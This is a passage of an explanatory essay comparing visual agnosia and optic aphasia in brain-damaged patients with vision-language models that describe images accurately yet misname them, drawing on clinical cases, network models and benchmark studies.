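# Describing without recognising: what correct verbal descriptions show about the abilities of vision-language models

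## What do describing, recognising and naming mean for a patient and for a model?

Recognising an object by sight means connecting how it looks with what one already knows about it. Most people do this so fast that it seems to be part of seeing, but brain damage can leave a person able to see objects and unable to recognise them. The 2025 review *Assessing higher-order visual functions* defines this condition, visual agnosia, as a failure to recognise things by sight despite adequate eyesight, language and general mental ability. People with visual agnosia can often describe or draw an object without being able to say what it is. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, show a pattern that looks similar. A VLM can accurately describe a photograph and then put it in the wrong class.

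The best-known human example is Dr P., a singer and music teacher whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The man who mistook his wife for a hat* (Sacks, 1983). Dr P.'s eyesight was good enough to find a pin on the floor. Sacks held up a glove and asked what it was. Dr P. examined it and reported "a continuous surface", folded in on itself, with five "outpouchings". When Sacks pressed him to say what it was, he suggested "a container of some sort", perhaps a purse for coins of five sizes. Sacks hinted that it might fit a part of the body, but Dr P. still did not recognise it.

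The glove scene is a useful illustration of the problem, but it is poor evidence because its accuracy is in doubt. In the 1983 essay, Dr P. never works out that he is looking at a glove. In the later book, as quoted by The New York Review of Books, he gets the glove on by accident and exclaims "My God, it's a glove!" The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, wondered whether Sacks had invented dialogue for dramatic effect. In December 2025 the New Yorker published an article by Rachel Aviv based on Sacks's journals. Psychiatric Times (2026) repeats a line from the journals in which Sacks confessed to guilt over "my lies, falsifications" in connection with the book.

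Better evidence comes from a former air force pilot who had suffered a stroke, whom M. Jane Riddoch and Glyn Humphreys studied for years. Scientific American's *When Blindness Is in the Mind, Not the Eyes* retells his case, calling him John. He could copy a drawing of St Paul's Cathedral faithfully but had no idea what he had drawn. He could often tell what general kind of thing he was looking at ("it's an animal"), but then called a goat a dog. He mistook a carrot for a paintbrush because it was long and had a tuft at the end.

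Suppose a VLM is shown a photograph of a yellow-headed warbler. It says that the bird has a round yellow head, a white body with a hint of grey, black eyes and a black tail, but when asked for the species, it answers "prothonotary warbler". The description is close to one that Kim and Ji (2024), in *Finer*, obtained from a version of the open VLM LLaVA-1.5 that they had trained further. The wrong species is invented for illustration, but the models they tested did often fail to name the right one. On iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave the right broad kind, such as "bird", for about 97 percent of images, the right narrower group for about 41 percent and the right species for 1.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 100, 83 and 19 percent. Both models date from 2023, and their scores don't show how well current systems perform, but *Benchmarking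 Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) still reports that VLMs struggle as the categories narrow towards species.

### Form, kind, recognition and name

Some patients shown a safety pin call it "something silver and shiny like a watch or a nail clipper", though many of them can make recognisable drawings of what is in front of them. Recognising an object requires the form a person perceives to call up what they know about the object, and this can fail while both perception of the form and the knowledge are reasonably intact. *Review of Martha Farah, visual agnosia*, a review of a psychologist's book on the syndrome, describes an old common-sense argument that leaves out this step. It holds that cases like John's cannot happen, because anyone who has a safety pin in full view and knows what a safety pin is must recognise it.

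It helps to separate four achievements that everyday talk runs together.

| | A person shown a glove | A VLM shown a yellow-headed warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Form | one folded surface, five outpouchings | yellow head, pale body, dark tail |
| Kind or use | a container; something to wear | a bird; a warbler |
| Recognition | the thing that goes on a hand in the cold, whatever word comes out | this species and none of its lookalikes, with what is known about it |
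| Name | "glove" | "yellow-headed warbler" |

Someone can trace the form of the five outpouchings without knowing what kind of object it is, whether clothing, a toy or part of a plant. Dr P. got a little further with "container", which is true, since a glove does contain a hand. But he seems to have inferred this from the hollow shape, much as John inferred a paintbrush from the tuft on the carrot. Inferring a possible use from an object's shape does not count as recognition, which requires remembering the actual use. A statement of kind or use should therefore be classed as description unless something shows that it came from stored knowledge.

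A third person might pull the glove onto the correct hand, or put it with the scarves, and call it a sock. Here recognition has succeeded and naming has failed. Clinicians call it optic aphasia when someone has this trouble naming objects by sight but can name the same objects by touch or from a definition. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* describes a patient, AA, who named 22 of 25 everyday objects when she felt them with her left hand out of sight, and 12 of the same 25 when she only looked. Most of her errors repeated or echoed an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she also called the tweezers and the battery a pencil sharpener. She called a token for an old public telephone a "pencil sharpener of the past". The noun is wrong, but telephone tokens are things of the past, so her answer reflected something about that particular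 object.

A patient can also name a face correctly without recognising it. Dr P. identified Einstein in a photograph by the hair and moustache, and his own brother by a square jaw and big teeth. Sacks doubted that Dr P. had recognised his brother rather than made a reasonable guess from one or two features.

McGinn also asked whether Dr P. had lost the concept of a glove or only the ability to apply it to what he saw. Sacks's essay offers only a hint. Shown a rose, Dr P. described "a convoluted red form with a linear green attachment" and allowed that it could be a flower. When he smelled it, he at once said "An early rose." He still knew the word and what a rose was, but could not get to either by sight. The equivalent test for a VLM is to give it a written description of the bird instead of the photograph.

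A VLM cannot show that it recognises a glove by putting it on. Its only output is text, so testing recognition apart from naming requires a question that the VLM can answer without producing the name. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) put the name into the question, asking, for example, "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" They then asked the same question with three wrong names from the same group of things, and counted the object as recognised only if the VLM answered yes to the true name and no to the other three. A VLM that always says yes fails this test, and one that answers at random passes one time in sixteen.

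The check distinguishes between errors that look alike. Asked which country a palace complex was in, one VLM answered "In Beijing". The photograph showed Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, and when the researchers asked whether it was Mukden Palace, the VLM replied that it was the Forbidden City, so it had failed to recognise the building. Asked where a moth was native to, a VLM answered the East Coast of North America. This was wrong, because the photograph showed a pale tussock moth, a species of Europe and Asia, but the VLM did confirm the moth's name when asked. Vo and colleagues repeated such questions with the name included to find out whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to retrieve it. A VLM's "yes" is still rather weak evidence of recognition, because it only links a picture to a name, and knowing what a moth is involves more than that.

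### From image to sentence

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, an adapter (here called the projector) and a language model (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024, *What's in the Image?*). The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the LLaVA models, the encoder is a version of CLIP, a network from OpenAI, that divides an image 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide, producing 24 × 24, or 576, patch vectors.

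OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions, so that the vector for an image lies close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions. This lets CLIP classify images by itself, although it cannot write sentences. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP the phrase "a photo of a ..." completed with each class name, and chose the class whose phrase vector had the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

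For that, the projector converts the patch vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In its simplest form this is one matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W the learned weights and H the result. Other designs use a small network of several layers, or a set of learned queries that collect information from the patches. The language model then receives one long sequence, first the image tokens in H and then the tokens of the question (a token is a word or a piece of one). It generates the answer a token at a time, each choice depending on everything before it:

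p(answer | image, question) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | H, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Information in this sequence flows only forwards, so the question and answer tokens can draw on the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot draw on the question. In a VLM laid out this way, the internal vectors at the image positions are the same whether the user asks for a description or a species. If the description is right and the species wrong, the difference arises either in how the later steps use those vectors or because the vectors lack details required to identify the species but not to give the description.

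To find out which information a VLM uses as it writes a description, Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, a large open VLM, to describe 80 photographs, and then blocked particular connections inside it. When they blocked the direct path from the image tokens to the answer, the VLM could use only what the question tokens had already absorbed from the image. It still wrote fluent descriptions, but they lost much of the detail. In one example, the original description had an elderly man in a kitchen, with glasses, a hat and a blue jacket. The altered description kept the glasses and the hat, but added a white beard and placed him outdoors among trees. Averaged over the photographs, the overlap between the objects in the original and altered descriptions was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead blocked the path from the image to the question tokens, the overlap fell to zero. The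 general impression of a scene therefore reaches the answer largely through the question tokens, while the words for fine details draw directly on the matching patches of the image.

A VLM's abilities depend as much on its training as on its layout. Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that are already trained, and the language model has already learned a great deal about birds from text alone. In the LLaVA recipe, they first train only the projector on captioned images, then train the projector and language model together on questions about images with reference answers. Both stages reduce the same loss, −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | H, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is large when the VLM gives low probability to the words of the reference text. If that text is "a small yellow bird on a wire", a VLM can achieve a very low loss without linking the plumage to a species. Consistent with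 this, Zhang and colleagues found that VLMs did better on classes that had appeared more often in their training data.

Recognition can therefore break down at several points. The encoder's vectors may lack the detail that separates two warbler species, or the projector may lose it. The language model may never have learned about the species, or it may have learned about it from text but fail to retrieve that knowledge when given a picture. Or every step may work until the last, when the VLM answers "a warbler" but the test requires the full name.

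### Ability, expression and two inferences

That last possibility requires distinguishing a *capability*, what a system can do under suitable conditions, from its *expression*, what the system does in a particular test. Researchers disagree about which conditions count as suitable. A *probe* is meant to examine a model without relying on expression. Researchers leave the model unchanged, record its internal vectors for many labelled images and train a simple classifier on them. If the classifier can tell the species apart in new images, the vectors contain the information needed to do so, whether or not the VLM uses it.

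The format of the question affects expression too. With an *open label set*, the system must come up with the class itself, while a *closed label set* gives it a list to choose from. A closed test is a *forced choice* if the system has to pick an option even when unsure, which has the advantage that the score for pure guessing is known. On a collection of car photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.1 percent with an open label set and 58.2 percent with a closed one. One reason for the gap is that the list narrows the options. Another is that they counted an answer as correct only if it contained the label, and the labels in that collection give make, model, body type and year, so "a Hyundai Santa Fe" would have counted as wrong.

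A correct answer can also mislead, because a VLM may reach it without using the image. It can rely on a *language prior*, an expectation learned from text or from typical pairs of questions and answers, such as that bananas are usually yellow. The usual check is image ablation, which removes or blanks the picture. Vo and colleagues replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their four VLMs still answered correctly. Together with the removal of yes/no and either-or questions, this left 2,116 of 4,400 questions about plants and animals.

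A *single dissociation* is good performance on one task and poor performance on another, like AA's with touch and sight. It may only mean that one task is harder, and naming a species is harder than noticing a yellow head. A *double dissociation* adds a second case with the opposite pattern, so a difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both. C.K., a man with agnosia after a head injury, failed to recognise everyday objects but recognised famous faces as well as healthy people did, while people with prosopagnosia can have severe trouble with faces and much less with objects. For VLMs, the opposite pattern would be naming the species correctly but describing the animal wrongly.

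People often infer from a correct description that a patient or a machine has an ability. For example, they conclude that a VLM can recognise a bird because it described the bird correctly. They also infer from a wrong label that an ability is missing, as when they conclude that a VLM cannot recognise a species because it gave the wrong species name. Both inferences can go wrong in known ways.

A system may give a wrong label because it fails to reach or express knowledge it has, as AA's answers and the car labels suggest. A correct description, on the other hand, may be too general to prove much. When Kim and Ji gave GPT-4V a photograph of the dragonfly *Orthetrum triangulare*, it listed an elongated body, two pairs of wings, six legs, compound eyes and a segmented abdomen. All of this is true of any dragonfly, so a writer who knew only the word "dragonfly" could have produced the list without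 seeing the photograph. The reference description that Kim and Ji compiled from Wikipedia includes a dark face, bluish eyes and a black thorax with a broad apple-green stripe on each side. A VLM that reported the stripe would have given some evidence that it had picked up what sets the species apart, though it might still not know which species has that stripe.

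## How do clinicians tell a failure to recognise from a failure to name?

In 1889 the neurologist Carl Samuel Freund introduced the term optic aphasia for patients who could not name objects they saw, although they seemed to know what the objects were. Some could mime how to use an object they had just failed to name. A year later Heinrich Lissauer described a disorder that looks much the same in a short examination. People with it also fail to name objects by sight and succeed by touch, but they fail because they do not know what they are looking at. Laura Veronelli and colleagues trace this history in *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* and describe the difference as one between "knowing what the object is" and "knowing how the object is named".

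Lissauer called this disorder *associative* agnosia and distinguished it from *apperceptive* agnosia, in which a person has lost so much of the ability to perceive shape that they can barely begin to recognise objects. A person with associative agnosia perceives shape well enough but cannot connect it with what they know. Clinicians still describe this as a perception "stripped of its meaning", a phrase of Milner and Teuber's quoted in *Assessing higher-order visual functions*.

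*Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* (Haigh, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) compares two men near opposite ends of this range. JW's brain was starved of oxygen when he was 35, which damaged the back of both hemispheres. He has trouble judging size and shape and separating a figure from its background, though he can still picture objects from memory. SM injured his right temporal lobe, which is further forward, in a road accident at 18. He judges length, size and orientation normally and can copy drawings of whole scenes, but he has trouble recognising objects. The researchers recorded electrical activity from each man's scalp while he watched flickering checkerboards, and trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which checkerboard was on the screen. With JW's recordings, its accuracy was low at around 100 milliseconds, when the signal probably comes from the first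 visual area of the cortex. With SM's, it was good at first and low after 500 milliseconds. This fits an early fault in JW's visual processing and a later one in SM's. But checkerboards are not meaningful objects, so the experiment cannot show what SM fails to retrieve when he looks at a real object.

Associative agnosia and optic aphasia are easy to confuse because patients with either can say true things about an object they cannot name, but the kinds of things they say differ. A patient who swings an imaginary hammer, or says "it's for knocking in nails", but cannot find the word fits optic aphasia. Someone with associative agnosia can draw the hammer, or describe it as a stick with a heavy lump at one end, without knowing what it is or what it is for.

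In *Visual Agnosia* (2004), the psychologist Martha Farah quotes a case of associative agnosia that Rubens and Benson published in 1971. Their patient thought that a stethoscope might be a watch, and described it as "a long cord with a round thing at the end". He could not say what a cigarette lighter was until the examiner lit it. He never managed to describe or demonstrate the use of an object that he could not name, and when he gave a wrong name, his gesture fitted the wrong name. His failure was therefore one of recognition, because if he had known what the object was and only picked the wrong word, he should have gestured its correct use.

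The same man's case also shows that a "yes" can be weak evidence of recognition. When the examiner told him the name of an object, he would usually nod and say "Yes, I see it now", and could then often point out its parts, such as the stem and bowl of a pipe. When the examiner suggested that it might not really be a pipe, he replied that he would take the examiner's word for it. He never wavered like this about things he had touched or heard. Vo and colleagues' test of VLMs includes wrong names, which guard against this kind of agreement.

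### What each test isolates

Clinicians cannot observe recognition directly, so they give a series of tasks that each leave out some step between seeing an object and saying its name. The order varies, but naming by touch and naming from a spoken definition are natural first tests because neither uses sight. A patient who also fails these may have general difficulty finding words (anomia) or may have lost knowledge of the object itself. Farah gives an example of lost knowledge in a woman with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys general knowledge. Asked "Have you ever been to America?", she replied, "What's America?" A patient who passes both tests has the knowledge and the words, so could have either associative agnosia or optic aphasia, which these tests cannot distinguish.

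Clinicians use matching and copying tasks to test how well a patient perceives form. In a matching task, the patient says whether two lines have the same length or slant, or picks the shape identical to a target. Rubens and Benson's patient could match drawings of objects he could not identify, and he copied them very well. People with apperceptive agnosia fail these tasks.

In the next test, the *object decision* task, the examiner mixes drawings of real animals with drawings of invented ones, such as a half-camel, half-giraffe, and asks which are real. The patient has to compare each drawing with a stored memory of how animals look, but does not need to know what a camel eats or where it lives. Passing therefore suggests that the patient can access visual memory, but does not show whether they can use it to retrieve what they know about the animal.

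Three further tests are meant to check whether a patient knows what an object is without requiring its name. In sorting, the patient puts pictures into broad groups such as animals and tools. In picture association, the patient chooses which of two pictures goes with a third. In the best-known version, one item is a pyramid, which goes with a palm tree. In miming, the patient shows how to use the object. In principle, people with optic aphasia should do well on all three tests, and people with associative agnosia should do badly. Rubens and Benson's patient could match identical objects but could not group objects as clothing or food.

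Clinicians can also look at the kind of mistake a patient makes. Farah showed a man with associative agnosia a picture of a baseball bat on four occasions, and he called it a paddle, a knife, a baster and a thermometer, all of which are long and thin like a bat. In optic aphasia, the wrong names tend to be related in meaning to the object or to repeat an earlier answer. *Cognitive deficits associated with optic aphasia* (Rodrigues, Adda and colleagues, 2008) lists this as one of four signs that point away from agnosia. The other three are that patients can mime the use of things they cannot name, that picture quality makes little difference to them, and that they manage everyday life without trouble.

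People with associative agnosia generally recognise real objects best, photographs less well and line drawings worst. *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes* (Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman who could copy line drawings precisely but not name them, although she recognised real objects and photographs of them. An examiner would have missed her agnosia by using only real objects, or concluded from drawings alone that she could not recognise objects.

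Failing all of these tests does not rule out every kind of recognition, since some people with prosopagnosia react to familiar faces without being aware of recognising them.

### Do people with associative agnosia see normally?

Clinicians rely heavily on copying to diagnose associative agnosia, because a good copy seems to prove that the patient saw the object properly. Farah doubts this. She watched a patient copy a pen, a tea bag and a ring that he could not recognise. The finished drawings look good, but he worked very slowly and kept stopping to check each line against the original. Other researchers have called this way of copying "slavish" or "piecemeal". Farah concedes that the agnosia could cause it, since a person who does not recognise a ring is in effect copying a nonsense shape, which anyone might copy line by line.

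A patient of De Renzi and Lucchelli offers a way round this difficulty. She was worse than healthy people at picking out overlapping drawings of objects. If healthy people did better only because they recognised the objects, the gap should have narrowed when meaningless shapes replaced them. It stayed as wide as before, which suggests that she did not see the shapes normally either.

Ratcliff and Newcombe tested whether another man could perceive a whole figure. They gave him drawings of solid shapes, some of them impossible because their parts contradict one another in depth. He copied the drawings but could not tell the possible shapes from the impossible ones. Each corner of an impossible figure looks fine by itself, so a person can copy the figure corner by corner without grasping how the corners fit together. A correct list of an object's parts could also be produced one part at a time,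 without a grasp of the whole.

Riddoch and Humphreys proposed the term *integrative agnosia* for cases in which a patient perceives parts but fails to combine them. Their main evidence came from H.J.A., the former pilot who copied St Paul's Cathedral. Such patients often guess from a single feature, calling an animal a rat because it has a long tapering tail, or a pram a bicycle because its wheels have spokes. Farah accepts these observations but disputes the explanation. A part is always simpler than the whole that contains it, and an object has more parts than wholes, so almost any weakening of shape perception would leave a patient recognising an occasional part and guessing from it.

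Farah concludes that every person with associative agnosia whom researchers have examined closely has some abnormality of perception. Either the disorder is always a fault of perception, or it is a mistake to separate faulty perception from faulty memory. The distinction makes sense for a conventional computer, which builds a record of the input and compares it with separate stored records. A neural network instead stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, and the input sets off activity that spreads through them until it settles into a stable pattern. Damaging the connections therefore changes both what the network perceives and what it remembers. A VLM is also a neural network, but developers usually train its vision encoder and its language model separately at first, so asking which part is at fault makes rather more sense for a VLM than Farah thinks it does for the brain.

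In a diagnosis, "intact perception" can only mean perception good enough for the tasks the examiner chose. Matching two lines by length requires much less perceptual ability than telling a goat from a dog.

### Patient AA

The case of AA, who gave the "pencil sharpener" answers described earlier, shows how hard it can be to interpret the tests together. At 81, she had a stroke that damaged the back of her left hemisphere. She lost the right half of her visual field and most of her ability to read, but her speech remained nearly normal. Veronelli and colleagues gave her the tests below about a month later.

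| Test | AA's score | How she compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Naming real objects by sight | 12/25 | no norms |
| Naming the same objects by touch | 22/25 | no norms |
| Naming from a spoken definition | 36/38 | normal |
| Matching length, size and orientation | 25/30, 25/30, 26/30 | normal |
| Copying line drawings | 5/14 | below normal |
| Telling real from invented animals | 30/34 | normal |
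| Sorting pictures into three categories | 32/32 | no norms |
| Picture association, two versions | 35/52 and 41/76 | below normal |
| Miming use after seeing the object | 7/15 | no norms |
| Miming use after hearing its name | 15/15 | no norms |

She could name objects by touch and from definitions, which rules out a general loss of words or knowledge. Her perception also seems adequate, although her copies were poor. She left out or distorted details on the right and placed her drawings too far to the left, as one would expect of someone who cannot see the right side of the page. When she drew objects from memory, ten healthy people identified the drawings with almost no mistakes.

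The tests of meaning give conflicting results. Gerlach and Robotham's flowchart separates associative agnosia from optic aphasia by picture association, which people with associative agnosia fail and people with optic aphasia pass. By that rule, AA has associative agnosia, but she made no mistakes in sorting, which points to optic aphasia.

Veronelli and colleagues give two reasons for setting the association scores aside, and the first is much stronger. The patient chooses between a picture on the left and one on the right, and AA favoured the left. In the longer version, the correct picture was on the left in 38 trials and on the right in the other 38. She missed 10 of the first group and 25 of the second, so she scored 41 out of 76. Someone who always pointed left would have scored 38. We can infer very little from this score about what she understood, so it also doesn't support the view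 that she would have passed with the pictures placed one above the other.

Their second reason is that people may solve these puzzles in words. A healthy person thinks "pyramids are in Egypt, and so are palm trees", but a person with optic aphasia cannot find the words to do so. This may well be true of AA, but the argument is dangerous to rely on, because if an examiner can attribute any failure in a test of meaning to a missing word, no result from such a test could count against optic aphasia.

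AA's errors in miming are harder to explain without a failure to recognise. She had some difficulty with skilled movements in general, but she could mime all fifteen actions when given a spoken command such as "show me how to use a hammer". When she saw the objects instead, she mimed 7 of 15, or 47 percent, about the same as the 48 percent she scored when naming objects by sight. Another patient, JB, named 46 percent of objects by sight but mimed the use of 75 percent, and also named 75 percent by touch, according to McGuire and Plaut (1997) in *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics*. JB's miming therefore showed that he knew more about the objects than his naming by sight suggested, while AA's did not.

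A test of colour knowledge gives better evidence that AA recognised things. The examiners showed her black-and-white line drawings of 40 fruits, vegetables and manufactured objects with a conventional colour, such as a fire engine, and asked what colour each should be. She got all 40 right. The drawings had no colour, so if she worked only from them, she must have reached stored knowledge about many of the objects. She also found the colour words, although she scored only 17 out of 30 when naming patches of colour. This test is more demanding than sorting pictures into animals, vegetables and tools, but Veronelli and colleagues devised it themselves, and many objects share a colour.

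Her answer for the telephone token, "pencil sharpener of the past", is consistent with this. Ten of her thirteen errors in naming by sight were perseverations, or repetitions of an earlier answer, and she returned to the pencil sharpener even when shown a hammer ("used to sharpen the pencils"). The simplest explanation for her answer is that seeing the token called up part of its meaning, but not enough to replace the noun left over from before. But this is only one remark, and a worn metal disc may simply have looked old to her.

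Veronelli and colleagues also used AA's brain scan, mapping the damage onto scans of 100 healthy people to estimate which connections it had cut. These included fibres in the splenium, the rear part of the thick bundle that joins the two hemispheres. Some researchers regard extensive damage there as a mark of optic aphasia. Veronelli and colleagues conclude that her case is "more compatible" with optic aphasia than with associative agnosia. That seems about right, as long as it isn't taken to mean that she fully recognised what she saw and lacked only the word.

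### Why would sight fail to produce a name?

Optic aphasia is hard to explain with the simplest model of naming, in which a person sees an object, works out what it is, and then finds the word. If the damage were in vision, or between vision and meaning, patients should not be able to mime the use of an object they see. If it were between meaning and words, they should not be able to name the object by touch. Patients with optic aphasia can do both, and, as Farah points out, the model has no other place where the damage could be.

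Freund attributed optic aphasia to a disconnection of vision from language. A stroke destroys the visual cortex on the left, so only the right hemisphere receives visual information about the object, and damage to the splenium stops that information from reaching the language areas on the left. This explains why patients can still name objects from touch or from a definition. But later neurologists explained associative agnosia the same way, and strokes in the same territory can produce either condition. Schnider and colleagues suggested that complete damage to the splenium may leave the patient better off, because it lets the right hemisphere take over, while partial damage keeps the injured left hemisphere in control. Rodrigues and colleagues diagnosed optic aphasia in a lorry driver who named 25 of 60 pictures by sight and 15 of 15 objects by touch, but they found no damage to his splenium.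 Their diagnosis is less secure than it looks, because the tests they list include neither sorting nor miming.

Others put the disconnection inside the store of meaning. Beauvois proposed that people have separate stores of visual and verbal knowledge, and that the link between them is broken in optic aphasia. This explanation works well for patients whose main problem is with colours, but less well for those who can match a button to a zip, which look nothing alike but have the same function. To account for these patients, the visual store would also have to contain knowledge of function, making it a complete second copy of everything a person knows about objects, used only when they see them. Farah finds this as arbitrary as an earlier proposal that a direct route runs from sight to names and bypasses meaning. If such a route existed, one might expect to find patients who can name objects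 by sight with no idea what they are, but nobody has documented one.

#### Meaning in the right hemisphere

Coslett and Saffran proposed in 1989 that each hemisphere has its own store of meaning instead, and that visual information no longer reaches the left store but still reaches the right. Other research suggests that the right hemisphere distinguishes meanings less finely, which would explain why patients easily sort objects into broad groups but struggle with narrower distinctions. Coslett and Saffran's patient could also match spoken nouns to printed ones but had trouble with grammatical words, word endings and the sounds of words, which is how the right hemisphere reads without the left. This independent support is the theory's main attraction, but critics question whether the two hemispheres hold different kinds of meaning.

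Veronelli and colleagues use a version of this account to explain AA's odd mixture of scores. They suppose that her right hemisphere roughly identified an object, and that this information reached the left hemisphere through a smaller, undamaged bundle of fibres towards the front of the brain. In their account, the signal was too weak to select one word or gesture from its competitors, but it was enough when the examiner supplied a word, as in sorting. This explanation, which they describe as speculation, predicts their findings, including her score of 38 out of 40 when she had to point to the picture that matched a spoken noun. It also implies that her success at sorting depended partly on the examiner's help.

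#### Partial access to meaning

Riddoch and Humphreys argued in 1987 that there is only one store of meaning, and that people with optic aphasia have trouble reaching it from sight. They therefore classed optic aphasia as a kind of agnosia, which they called semantic access agnosia. To the objection that these patients can mime, they replied that a mime needs less knowledge than a name does. People pull on a sock and a shoe with nearly the same movement, so a patient who is unsure which of the two they are looking at can mime correctly and still give the wrong name. An object's shape also suggests what to do with it, so a patient may know to grasp a handle without knowing what it belongs to.

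Farah thinks this takes too little account of how well some patients mime. Lhermitte and Beauvois had a patient who misnamed more than a quarter of a large set of objects but made no mistakes in miming them. The wrong names he gave did not generally belong to objects with similar gestures, as they should have if vague gestures were hiding vague knowledge. Shape is also often a poor guide to how an object is used, since a needle looks like a toothpick and a bowl looks like a helmet.

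The best evidence for the partial-access view comes from a patient known as DHY. In *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual and Semantic Processing*, Hillis and Caramazza (1995) first showed that DHY had the full classic pattern, naming objects well from touch and from definitions but badly by sight, and doing well on the usual tests of meaning that require no name. They then changed those tests to require more detailed knowledge, still without asking for names, and DHY became far less accurate. The usual tests had been too easy to reveal the deficit. Someone who knows only that a carrot is a vegetable will sort it correctly every time, so a person can get a perfect score, such as AA's 32 out of 32, while knowing very little about each item. The same caution applies to LLaVA-1.5, which gave the right broad kind for 97 percent of wildlife photographs.

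One possible reply is that harder tests lead patients to reason in words, as Veronelli and colleagues suggested of AA. Another is that DHY had some loss of meaning in addition to optic aphasia, which would make the case less typical than it seemed. Neither reply makes the old tests conclusive. One patient has passed them with incomplete knowledge, so a pass doesn't prove that another patient's knowledge is complete.

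#### Damage in a network

McGuire and Plaut showed how partial damage could spare gestures and ruin names even if the store of meaning is undivided. They started from the observation that an object's appearance is a better guide to its use than to its name. A cup's handle and hollow shape suggest how to use it, and objects that look alike tend to have similar uses. But cups and caps look quite different, even though their names are nearly the same. McGuire and Plaut call the mapping from appearance to action *systematic*, because similar inputs lead to similar outputs, while the mapping from appearance to name is not.

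To see whether this matters, they trained a small artificial network on 100 random patterns, each made of 20 units that could be on or off. In the systematic task, the network had to reproduce the input pattern exactly, while in the unsystematic task it had to produce a different random pattern assigned to that input. They then removed some of the connections leading out of the input units. Removing 1 percent left the systematic task unaffected but cut the unsystematic one to 78 percent correct. Removing 10 percent cut the systematic task to 87 percent and the unsystematic one to 3.7 percent. In a systematic task, similar inputs have similar answers, so a degraded input can still lead to an answer that is nearly right. In an unsystematic task, the answers to similar inputs have nothing to do with the correct one.

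A second network was closer to the clinical case. It had inputs for vision and touch, outputs for action and speech, and one shared layer between them that represented meaning. McGuire and Plaut trained it on 100 made-up objects in ten families. Objects that looked alike had similar actions, but names were random, and the network learned to gesture sooner than it learned to name. Damage to its connections from vision would leave the path from touch intact, so in this design one store of meaning is enough to produce a naming problem that affects sight most. The objects were strings of zeros and ones, and the simulation shows only that such an explanation can work, not that it is true of patients.

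In 2002 Plaut developed the idea further in *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics*. He gave the network a spatial layout and a bias towards short connections. As it learned, units between vision and speech came to contribute more to naming seen objects, and units elsewhere contributed more to gesturing. The network still had a single system of meaning with no internal borders, but a small injury in one region could now impair a particular pairing of input and output. This is a compromise between a single store of meaning and several. It also gives an answer to Farah's objection about patients who mime perfectly, since the injury can fall mainly on the region that links sight to names.

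Farah, with Mark Sitton and Michael Mozer, proposed another network, with slight damage to two links, one between vision and meaning and the other between meaning and words. Such a network can correct a little noise by settling into the nearest pattern it has learned. It can therefore still mime what it sees, which depends only on the first damaged link, and name what it touches, which depends only on the second. Naming by sight depends on both, and the combined noise is too much for the network to correct. An experiment that Bisiach published in 1966 supports the idea. He asked patients who had trouble finding words but no agnosia to name full-colour paintings, plain line drawings, and line drawings with stray marks over them. The poorer pictures in effect added damage between vision and meaning to the patients' existing trouble with words. The patients named the paintings best and the marked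 drawings worst, and picture quality affected their naming more than their recognition.

These theories disagree about where meaning is stored and what has gone wrong, and the existing cases do not show which is right. But several of the theories imply that people with optic aphasia get less from seeing an object than healthy people do. If so, optic aphasia is rarely a pure failure of naming, and citing it as an example of perfect recognition without a name idealises the condition.

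### Patients who fit neither syndrome

K.D., the patient in Kwon and Lee's *Optic Aphasia*, shows how far a real case can be from that ideal. He was 79 when they tested him, nine years after a stroke. He could name none of 60 pictures, but he named 19 of 20 objects by touch and 35 of 60 items from spoken descriptions, which was an average score. He could also point to objects when he heard their names, and he showed no sign of agnosia at home, where he used everyday things without difficulty. These results suggest optic aphasia. But when he was shown ten objects and asked to mime their use, he failed the first two and answered "I don't know" to the rest. On a test where he had to pick the two related pictures out of three, such as the flute and the violin but not the frying pan, he got 24 of 30. Guessing would have given him about 10, but a person who recognised all the pictures should have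 missed very few. Kwon and Lee concluded that he had optic aphasia with some features of associative agnosia.

K.D. could use a pan at home but could not mime the use of an object in the clinic. A real pan has weight, stands on a stove and usually has food in it, so using it correctly may take less visual recognition than miming does. His success at home may therefore overstate how well he recognises objects. The miming test may also understate his recognition. Some researchers believe it is a bad test because many patients diagnosed with optic aphasia are poor at miming.

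Some researchers conclude from such cases that optic aphasia is a mild form of associative agnosia. They can cite a patient who first had agnosia and later had optic aphasia, apparently as he recovered. Farah's two-injury model can also explain this history without treating the conditions as a single disorder. It describes patients by how much damage they have between vision and meaning, and how much between meaning and words. Severe damage of only the first kind causes agnosia, severe damage of only the second kind causes anomia, and moderate damage of both kinds causes optic aphasia. A patient would therefore move from agnosia to optic aphasia if the path from vision to meaning partly recovered but a smaller fault remained between meaning and words.

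## Do vision-language models misclassify what they can describe?

The best-known evidence that vision-language models misclassify what they can describe comes from *Finer*, in which Kim and Ji tested five models on six collections of photographs of wildlife, birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. They asked for a broad category first and then for narrower ones, and counted an answer as correct if the right label appeared in its first 20 tokens. All five models, including LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, did much worse on narrow categories than on broad ones.

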